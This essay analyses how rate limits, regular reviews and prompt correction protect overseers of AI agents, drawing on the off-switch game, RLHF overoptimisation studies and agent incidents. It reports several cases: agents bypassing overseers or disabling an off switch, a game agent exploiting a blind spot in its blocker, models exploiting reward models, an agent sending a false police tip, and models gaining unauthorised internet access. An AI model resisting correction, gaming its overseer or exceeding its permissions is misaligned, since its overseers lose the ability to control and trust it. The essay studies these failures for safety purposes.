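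With weekly reviews, a is 8 at the first review, so the overseer switches the proxy to b. During the second week, the agent transfers 7 units back, which returns a to 1 and true utility to 4. If the overseer continues this way, the state swings between a = 1 and a = 8 indefinitely, and true utility alternates between 4.00 and 4.24. Every change in this example is easy to reverse, but reversing it every week produces no lasting improvement. In the Alignment Newsletter, Flo found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even when the agent can undo its movements. Overshooting is more serious when changes are irreversible.

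A fixed limit guarantees improvement here until a is within half a step of 5, where a step is the amount the agent transfers between reviews. After that, the overseer can tighten the limit or stop the agent. Suppose the overseer allows a transfer of 2 units before the first review and then halves the allowance each time. The agent moves a from 1 to 3, then to 4, 4.5 and 4.75, and true utility rises to 4.38, 4.45, 4.467 and 4.471. The overseer could get the same result at a constant speed by halving the time between reviews instead.

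In this example, an overseer who stops the agent at a = 4 already has about 95% of the possible gain, so there is little reason to take ever more careful steps.

An overseer who wants true utility to rise throughout, not just stay above its last reviewed level, needs a stricter limit. Hadfield-Menell describes the improvement neighbourhood as an area in which the most sensitive attributes stay the same. In the example, a stops being the more sensitive attribute at 5, so on this reading the agent may transfer 5 − a, half of what the looser limit allows. From a = 1, it may transfer 4 units, each of which raises true utility.

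Calculating either limit requires detailed knowledge of true utility, which real overseers may lack. Neth considers a less demanding rule he calls "chill optimization". The overseer lets the agent pursue the best available proxy, stops it when true utility starts to fall, looks for a better proxy and tries again. The overseer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. The rule does not guarantee improvement, because true utility may fall from the first step.

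With a rate limit, the overseer loses much less utility by following such a rule. If the agent transfers 1 unit a day and reviews happen every three days, the overseer notices the decline at a = 7 and stops the agent there. True utility is then 0.07 lower than at the previous review but still 0.38 above its starting value. At 10 units a day, a would already be 10 at the first review, and true utility would be well below its starting value.

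Stopping early can also lose much more than it does in this example. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a cautious stopping rule on agents that learn by pursuing a numerical reward. The rule prevented overoptimisation in every case, but the agents lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule has to allow for many possible true rewards, so these losses probably result more from an overseer's uncertainty than from stopping as such.

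### Where the guarantee runs out

Regular reviews can bring the overseer as close to the best state as their patience allows when there are only two attributes, but with more attributes the guarantee may stop holding much earlier. It requires some group of at most J attributes to be strictly more sensitive than the rest, which is impossible once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied.

Suppose that in the recommendation system, revenue, engagement and diversity are each at 3 and well-being is at about 8.54. The squares add up to 100, so the budget is fully used. True utility is about 17.5, below the maximum of 20. Well-being takes up too much of the budget, but a proxy can include only two attributes, and the other three are tied for most sensitive.

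If the overseer chooses revenue and engagement, the agent may take the budget from diversity instead of well-being. Cutting diversity from 3 to 2 allows revenue and engagement to rise to about 3.39 each, but true utility falls to about 17.3. An efficient agent can make this change in arbitrarily small steps, so no rate limit would turn the loss into a gain.

### Propositions 2 and 5: an agent without side effects

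The difficulty in that example is a side effect, since the agent makes its gains by reducing an attribute the overseer didn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly constant. The proxy is again true utility with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their current values. Because this agent never changes those attributes, the proxy equals true utility in every state the agent can reach (Proposition 2).

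Such an agent needs no rate limit. It cannot overoptimise, because it stops increasing the proxy exactly when it stops increasing true utility. If it reached its goal in a second and then waited a year for a review, its speed would not make the overseer worse off.

The drawback is that the agent may be unable to do much. In the two-attribute example, an agent that has to hold b at 9 has no budget left to raise a, so it changes nothing. The recommendation system has the same problem if revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being are held at 7. The agent can only divide a small share of the budget between revenue and engagement, and that share is already divided in the best way.

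Proposition 5 combines this agent with regular reviews. At each review, the overseer needs to put only two attributes in the proxy, the most and the least sensitive, and the agent trades one against the other without changing the others.

The recommendation system with three attributes at 3 shows how this works:

| Review | Attributes in the proxy | Both end at | True utility afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
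| Start | – | – | 17.5 |
| 1 | Revenue (3) and well-being (8.54) | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| 2 | Engagement (3) and well-being (6.40) | 5 | 19.4 |
| 3 | Diversity (3) and revenue (6.40) | 5 | 20 |

After three reviews, all four attributes are at 5 and true utility is at its maximum. Efficiency and bounded speed would not have guaranteed the overseer any improvement from the same starting point.

According to Proposition 5, this procedure converges to the best state in general. In the proof, true utility never falls and cannot exceed its highest feasible value, so it must converge to some level. At that level, the whole budget must be in use and all the sensitivities must be equal, since otherwise some pair of attributes could still be traded off to increase true utility. Because utility is assumed to be concave and the constraint convex, a state with equal sensitivities and no unused budget is at least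 as good as any other feasible state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an agent of this kind would be hard to build. Another reviewer of their paper doubted that anyone should want one. If a tree is growing and the proxy doesn't mention its height, the agent has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. The reviewer concluded that the method suits only environments where nothing but the agent causes change. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty would let the tree grow, but it needs a reliable estimate of what would have happened without the agent.

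With a rate limit, an agent doesn't need to avoid side effects perfectly. It can still disturb things nobody mentioned, but the limit keeps the disturbance between reviews small enough that an efficient agent's gains outweigh it. The better an agent is at avoiding side effects, the less its overseer needs to slow it down.

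## What the guarantee assumes, and tests from language-model training

Bounded speed and regular reviews guarantee improvement only if the overseer and the agent also meet other conditions. The overseer has to see the state of the world, know which attributes currently matter most, and want the same things from one review to the next. The agent has to work without waste and accept correction. Real overseers and agents will not fully meet these conditions, so it matters how far they can fall short before the guarantee fails.

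### Seeing the world and knowing what matters

At each review in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the overseer sees every attribute and the whole path to the current state. Real overseers see less, in part because the designers of the recommendation system have no good measure of community well-being. Some systems also learn to look better than they are. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

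Slowing the agent down does not solve this problem. In the two-attribute example, true utility is √a + √b, and the agent moves units from b, which starts at 9, to a, which starts at 1. Suppose the overseer can see a but not b, and assumes that b is still 9. They will think utility is more sensitive to a than to b until a also reaches 9. By then b has fallen to 1 and true utility is back at its starting level of 4, however slowly the agent moved the units.

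The overseer must also know which attributes utility is most sensitive to. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that this requires knowing the true utility function and the constraint, and that an overseer who knew the true utility function could just give it to the agent. The reviewer added that people often don't know which attributes matter most to their own utility.

A partial reply is that people can recognise what matters most now without being able to list everything they care about. A hospital manager may know that the hospital is short of nurses today, even if she could never list everything a good hospital needs. But the proxy also has to give the attributes it includes the right relative weights, which takes more than knowing that they are important.

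The overseer does not need to know the sensitivities exactly. If each estimate is within e of the true value, the overseer can trust the ranking of any two attributes whose estimates differ by more than 2e. At the start of the two-attribute example, the sensitivities are 0.50 and 0.17, so errors of 0.16 in each would not reverse the ranking. When a is 4 and b is 6, the sensitivities are 0.25 and 0.20, and errors of 0.03 in each could reverse it. The overseer therefore needs the most accurate estimates near the best state, though a small step in the wrong direction also does the least harm there.

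### Wanting the same things at every review

Another reviewer doubted that a fixed list of numbers, combined into a single score, can capture human preferences at all. For broad tasks, people often have several objectives and no settled way to trade them off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave three issues to future work: uncertainty about preferences, limits on human rationality, and how to combine several people's preferences.

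Theorem 3 uses only the utility function that applies during one interval, so an overseer who changes their mind at a review can write a new proxy and still get an improvement by their new standard. But these improvements may not add up over several intervals. If an overseer wants more of a in odd weeks and more of b in even weeks, the agent can move two units one way in the first week and two units back in the second. The two moves cancel out, even though each was an improvement by that week's standard.

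Groups face this problem even if no member changes their mind, because different members may prevail at different reviews. In the Alignment Newsletter issue that covers the paper, editor Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, discusses Iyad Rahwan's proposal for handling contested goals. The people an AI system affects would agree on its goals and revise them as they saw what it did, while specific delegates handled immediate oversight. The guarantee would then apply to what the delegates want, and the public would still have to check that the delegates want the right things.

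### Working without waste

It is odd to assume that an agent with an incomplete goal is efficient, because its proxy doesn't reward it for sparing the attributes the proxy leaves out. The best defence is that waste uses up budget the agent could have used to increase its proxy, so the agent has a reason to avoid waste in the long run, though not necessarily at every step.

Fortunately, the agent does not have to be perfectly efficient for small changes to help. Suppose that a share w of whatever the agent takes from b is lost on the way to a. A small transfer still raises true utility if

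w < 1 − (sensitivity of b ÷ sensitivity of a).

At the start of the two-attribute example, the agent can waste up to two-thirds of what it takes. When a is 4 and b is 6, the limit falls to about 18%. An overseer who knows roughly how wasteful an agent is can therefore stop it while the most sensitive attributes still have a large enough lead.

### Accepting correction: the off-switch game

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say a key condition is that the agent must not obstruct correction, and for this they cite a model from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

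In the game, an agent has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the overseer. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the overseer to either let it proceed or switch it off. The agent wants whatever is best for the overseer but isn't sure what that is.

As an invented example, suppose the agent believes its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the overseer and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the agent waits for an overseer who always decides correctly, only a good plan goes ahead, so waiting is worth 6 on average. If the overseer decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is still better than acting at once if e is below 40%.

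An agent that is certain of its goal, however, has a reason to bypass the overseer if there is any chance of human error. If it knows that the plan is worth 10, acting yields 10 and waiting yields 10 × (1 − e), where e is the chance of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove both results in general. With a perfectly rational overseer, the agent never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the plan could turn out to be good or bad. An agent that is certain of the plan's value has a reason to bypass any overseer who is not perfectly rational.

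For an agent whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

σ² × (responsiveness of the overseer) − |μ| × (probability that the overseer overrules the agent).

Responsiveness is the average increase in the probability that the overseer approves the plan, per unit increase in the plan's value. Uncertainty thus makes the agent more willing to wait, while poor human judgement makes it less willing. Being less willing is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

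Designers cannot simply make an agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Additional uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The game also has only one round, and the agent can learn what the overseer wants only from the overseer's decision. If it could learn this in another way, it might disable the switch first and find out afterwards. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and human error typically unrealistic, so it extends the results to any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of error.

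The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has none of this uncertainty. It takes each proxy as given, and the model's rules force it to accept a new one. A real agent that planned beyond the next review could foresee that a new proxy would lower its score on the current one. If it tried to prevent the replacement, a rate limit would offer little protection, since disabling a switch may be a tiny change to the world by any measure of distance. One reader of the Alignment Newsletter commented that the model seems well suited to studying what happens after researchers have solved this problem.

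*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds deference into the goal instead. Nayebi's agent has five objectives in strict order of priority, with waiting for the overseer first and ordinary usefulness last. He proves that in a one-round game such an agent waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth, even if the overseer makes mistakes. But designers would have to teach the agent all five objectives accurately, which Nayebi acknowledges remains difficult. He also proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent. An agent that always waits for approval can still do harm on balance if its overseer is not vigilant.

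### Whether AI systems are maximisers at all

Shah called the paper a nice formalisation of several important ideas. But in the same issue, discussing a different article, he said he did not much like the model in which AI risk comes from systems that maximise the wrong utility function. He thought this was probably a minority view. In the comments he explained that he does not think expected utility maximisers are a good model of what AI systems will be like by default.

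If Shah is right, there is less reason to expect an agent to drive every unmentioned attribute to its minimum, as in Theorem 1. The case for a rate limit does not depend on this, because acting slowly also limits the harm an agent does through a misunderstanding or a software fault before someone corrects it. The guarantee of improvement is more fragile, because it requires the agent to raise its proxy efficiently, which an agent that isn't really pursuing the proxy may not do.

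A NeurIPS reviewer also objected in 2020 that the model assumes general-purpose agents, while engineers build AI systems for specific, limited tasks. This objection is much weaker now that general-purpose agents are widely used.

### Language models and a fixed reward model

The closest experimental tests come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which response people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy objective, and each new round of human comparisons gives developers a chance to correct it.

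In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when nobody corrects a proxy reward. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and used them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its gold score.

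The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described it as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model. KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over their responses, in units called nats. They compared best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

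- Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. According to these formulas, each method loses its entire gain at a fixed multiple of the distance at which its own gold score peaks: twice that distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation.

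They noted that the curves closely resemble those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The cause is similar but not identical. The reward model becomes unreliable for responses unlike those in its training data, rather than leaving out attributes by design. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

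How far a language model can safely move depends on how much human feedback it is trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the permitted KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Developers should therefore let the permitted divergence grow only with the logarithm of the data. A developer with about 1,000 comparisons would need about a million to double the permitted divergence.

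### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of regular correction. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by

β × d × log k.

Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail for very small steps and did not test it.

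Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such an experiment with four rounds. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. A gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters on these choices, then optimised the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

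After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence in every version that restarted the language model from its original state each round. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Results also improved substantially when the researchers used only the latest comparisons, so more data cannot be the whole explanation. Most of the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

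The starting point of each round made a large difference:

| Language model at the start of each round | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The original model | Most robust, but each round discards the previous round's training |
| A blend of the previous round's starting and final models | Improved steadily on average, but did not rescue badly overoptimised runs |
| The final model of the previous round | Average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

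The result for the third option is worrying for anyone who wants to apply the theorem outside training, because an agent that acts on the world has to continue from wherever its last interval ended, and its overseer usually cannot restore the original state. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to prolonged training, which made the model's responses less varied and left it less able to improve. The failure shows that a new proxy may not repair the damage from a step that was too long. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model had already overshot in earlier rounds and the researchers did not keep each round within an improvement neighbourhood.

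Wolf and colleagues also explain why repeated retraining may not converge. A known theorem guarantees convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the language model's responses. Their training method does not ensure this condition.

Correction can also go wrong because the agent influences what its overseer learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that a language model that exploits its reward model's errors can produce training data that reinforces them. In a small simulation, the standard method first approached the best outcome and then drifted away from it. The drift was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

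Their remedy changes the training objective to account for the language model's influence on the next reward model. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, the adjusted version won 63% of comparisons with the standard one, excluding ties. But that version had access to the simulated true preferences when choosing responses, and a version without this access won only 55%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's overseer doesn't have this problem, because the agent cannot affect the overseer's knowledge of what they want.

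### A limit on step size with real users

Meta has used a similar cycle on chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions, eight of which the company deployed after the public launch in July 2024. For each version, the developers collected new conversations, retrained their reward models and updated the chatbot. They then compared the new version with the previous one in a week-long trial with randomly chosen users. They wanted each update to be large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting the reward models.

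Seven of the eight versions increased user engagement. The exception was version 12, for which one measure of engagement barely changed in the trial and the other fell by 2.9%. The reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations, but 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Nie and colleagues now try to keep this win rate below 65% and ideally at about 60%. In effect, they treat an unusually large gain on the proxy as a sign that a step was too long.

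This is good evidence that limited steps and regular measurement can improve a chosen target under real conditions. But the target was engagement, which is itself a proxy, so the trials could not show whether users were better off. A company could correct its reward model until it predicted engagement perfectly and still harm users.

### Step-size guarantees in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also has theorems in which small steps guarantee improvement. In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford studied an agent that mixes two policies, or rules for choosing actions. It follows a new policy with probability a and its old one otherwise. In simplified form, their bound is

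gain in reward ≥ G × a − c × a²,

where G is the gain per unit of a that the agent would predict from situations it meets under the old policy, and c is a constant. The squared term appears because a changed policy leads the agent into different situations, where the prediction is less accurate. If G is positive, any step smaller than G/c is sure to help, and the guaranteed gain is greatest at half that size. The bound behind Theorem 3 has the same shape.

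Trust-region methods, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, extend the idea to changes other than mixing. Their bound is

new reward ≥ predicted reward − C × D,

where D is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation and C is another constant. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the two bounds are closely related. Proximal policy optimisation, the method that both Gao and Wolf used, is a simpler descendant that discourages large updates without guaranteeing improvement.

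These bounds apply to the reward the agent trains on. If that reward is a proxy, small steps guarantee only that the proxy rises steadily. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the training method limited every update, but the gold score still eventually fell because nobody replaced the reward model.

Gao and colleagues also penalised the language model's total distance from its starting point, which had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The restraint on each update, which limits how fast the model changes, appeared to cause less overoptimisation than this penalty, but the researchers did not know why.

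### Change in a model and change in the world

All these experiments and step-size theorems concern how much a model changes per update or training round, not how much an agent changes the world per unit of time. In the simulated experiments, a gold model supplied the corrections, so no person had to notice a problem or decide what to do about it. Wolf and colleagues could complete all four rounds in about 35 hours.

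How fast a model changes does not determine how fast it changes the world. A model that developers have stopped training can still send messages or place orders as fast as its connections allow. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, well-targeted change to a model can have a large effect on its behavior within a small KL budget. Meta's trials came closest to limiting change in the world. Each new version typically went to about 10% of users for a week, so a bad one could affect only some users before the developers saw the results.

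## How long people take to notice, decide and act

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, corrections are instant. Real overseers need time to work out what is wrong and fix it, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime.

### The parts of a response

To correct a harmful change, somebody has to notice it, understand its cause, decide what to do and carry out the decision. If the overseer looks only at reviews, noticing can take a whole review interval. The other three steps make up the delay that follows. The most an agent can change before a correction takes effect is therefore

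speed × (review interval + delay).

The bottle factory could safely make 50,000 bottles a week with a review every four weeks and a further two weeks to stop the lines, given that its owner could afford to lose 300,000 bottles. Suppose those two weeks divide up as follows:

| Step | Time | Bottles made meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing that bottles aren't selling | Up to 28 days | 200,000 |
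| Understanding why | 4 days | 29,000 |
| Deciding to stop | 3 days | 21,000 |
| Shutting down the lines | 7 days | 50,000 |

More frequent reviews shorten only the time it takes to notice a problem. Even if the owner checked sales every hour, the factory would run for another two weeks after he noticed one, so it could never safely make more than 150,000 bottles a week.

The formula also assumes that every review reveals the harm. If the harm starts at a random moment and each review has a 50% chance of revealing it, people take one and a half review intervals on average to notice it, instead of half an interval. For the factory, the average rises from two weeks to six, and the owner could wait much longer.

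### Blocking harmful moves before they happen

An overseer can avoid this loss by checking each action before the agent takes it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with agents learning to play three Atari games. At each step, a person saw the screen and the agent's proposed action. If the action was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.

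The researchers defined a catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Two of the researchers acted as overseers and watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training. They slowed the games down so that they could keep up, which was in effect a rate limit. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds on average to process each observation.

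The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and ran the games at normal speed with the Blocker in charge. The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. Other agents, which the researchers penalised for catastrophes but did not block, never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting how bad the catastrophes were.

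Road Runner was harder. An early Blocker worked well for about 16 million frames, until the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level, where points were easier to earn, and the Blocker did not detect the danger in that corner. By then no person was checking the agent's moves, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker, after which the death rate was a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

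Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds to check each observation, and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about once in 100,000 observations. If attempts had been that rare from the start, a person would have had to watch for 110 days without a break to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimated time was at least a year. This kind of supervision therefore takes more human time as the agent gets safer, because the overseer has to watch more harmless moves to see each harmful one.

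The task was also unusually easy for the overseer. The researchers chose only catastrophes that a person with no skill at the game could prevent at the last moment. Many real mistakes become unavoidable long before the damage appears, so an overseer who wants to prevent them has to understand where the agent's actions are leading.

Later research has tried to automate more of this work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system for training physical robots in which a second AI agent learns when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person can still take over if needed.

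### Minutes: people supervising coding agents

People who use AI agents at work rarely check every move. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in a single turn, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

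The length of an agent's turn is closer to the time between reviews than to a person's reaction time, because a user who is watching can step in before the turn ends, but one who is away finds out only afterward. Even the median turn is long enough for serious damage, since one coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds.

New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who have had 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may well be a better use of people's attention. But without approval beforehand, people usually step in only after the agent has acted, so they depend more on noticing problems quickly. The interruption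 rate does not measure how quickly they notice them.

### Months: the false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The company was having the model make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the use of personal data. They did not forbid the model to fill in and send a form.

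Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and then stopped the testing process that had produced it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The company told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, so noticing took almost nine-tenths of the 81 days. The police, who had known nothing about the incident, called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

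It may have taken so long partly because of where Anthropic looked first. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese trade-press article, the company began reviewing its models' records in July but concentrated on cybersecurity evaluations. It later extended the review to tests that connect to real websites. The article also reports that Anthropic finished its technical checks before telling the police, which would explain at least some of the nine days. People affected by an agent's mistake may be unable to respond until the agent's overseer has finished investigating.

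The tip did little harm because the police website marked it as spam and it never reached investigators. Police staff also review every tip before anyone follows it up, so a person would have checked it even if it had passed the spam filter. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The agent's overseer noticed nothing for ten weeks, so the protection came from the police's own slow procedure for handling tips.

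Noticing also took most of the time in another incident at Anthropic, although this one involved people misusing a model. A few contractors obtained a digital key that let them use the company's models outside their assigned work, and they had this access for several weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outsider alerted the company in April 2026 and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. If "several weeks" means three, Anthropic was unaware of the problem for over 99% of the time it lasted.

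These are single cases that one company published, and they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. If anything, this makes typical noticing times look shorter than they are.

### Years: legislation

When a legislature oversees AI, deciding and acting can take far longer than noticing. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers have since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The earlier date is six years and eight months after the proposal.

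AI agents came into wide use in the meantime. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act is based on a tacit assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release, which is much less true of an agent that plans and adapts. Some of the delay is useful because it gives lawmakers time to negotiate and companies time to prepare. But a legislature is too slow to stop a particular agent in time, so it can only require that somebody faster be able to stop it.

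To see what these times mean for a rate limit, suppose that an overseer can tolerate 1,000 harmful actions before a correction takes effect.

| Time | What it covers | Highest safe speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 seconds | A median Claude Code turn | 22 actions a second |
| 45 minutes | One of the longest turns | 22 actions a minute |
| 72 days | Discovering the false tip | 14 actions a day |
| 6 years 8 months | From the AI Act's proposal to its first high-risk duties | 3 actions a week |

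The first three rows leave out the steps that come after noticing, so the true limits would be lower still.

### Why responses may get slower as agents improve

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. She called this an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents.

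People may be slow to notice problems because AI agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Users who repeatedly approve harmless requests stop reading them closely, an effect that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users also rely on shortcuts. For instance, experienced developers may assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

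People may also come to understand less about the work they delegate to an AI system. Developers who leave the coding to an agent become less familiar with the code and find it hard to fix even simple faults. Over time they may lose the skills they would need to take over, and newcomers may never acquire them. When they notice a problem, they have to study the code before they can decide what to do.

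Mitchell and colleagues add that training can make this worse. If developers treat a user's approval as evidence of good work, they may end up rewarding agents for confident summaries and simplified plans that tired users approve quickly. An agent that can predict which parts of its work its overseer won't inspect could also confine its failures to those parts.

Their evidence comes largely from older kinds of automation, chatbot studies and users' own accounts. It is about how well people oversee rather than how fast, so the claim that response times will lengthen is an inference. The Claude Code figures are partly evidence against it, since experienced users interrupt more often. People may also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions and follow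 a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are improving.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether reviewers catch them. Because the organisers know when they planted each error, they could also measure how long reviewers take to notice it and whether they are getting slower.

### What AI tools can shorten

AI can also help the overseer, which is the obvious reply to Mitchell and colleagues. It can read far more than people can, and Anthropic used it this way after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*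 (2026). A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review those 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each.

An earlier, less thorough AI-assisted search covered about 141,000 transcripts and led to the discovery of three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic found that set only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group. The fourth incident went unnoticed for more than six months, partly because the quick search had left out those transcripts.

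AI can also act on what it detects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The response time for these dangers is close to zero because people made the decision in advance. But as with Wiener's failsafe devices, they first had to recognise the danger. The test that produced the false tip was meant to use real websites, so internet access would not have looked unexpected. ITmedia reports that Anthropic has since decided to cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work.

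People's understanding is harder to speed up safely. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too readily. An overseer who accepts a mistaken explanation will decide sooner but correct the wrong thing.

AI tools change deciding less than they change noticing or acting, at least while people still make the decisions. Somebody with the authority to stop the agent has to weigh the downsides of stopping it, and several people may have to agree. Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are meant to slow this step down, such as having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. That seems a reasonable use of some of the time saved by noticing problems faster.

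Carrying out a decision can be quick when it means revoking a key or stopping a program, as both of Anthropic's cases show. It takes longer when people have to recall goods, repair damage or comply with a new law, and AI that reads transcripts doesn't help much with that.

Suppose AI tools cut the time it takes to notice and understand a problem in the bottle factory to zero. The owner would still need three days to decide and seven to shut down the lines, so the factory could safely make 210,000 bottles a week, about four times as many as before. If the same progress in AI made the control program ten times faster, the owner would be worse off than before he had the tools, unless he limited the program's speed. He would also need to know his safety margin, which is how much more harm the business could take before the damage became irreversible.

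## When a change cannot be undone

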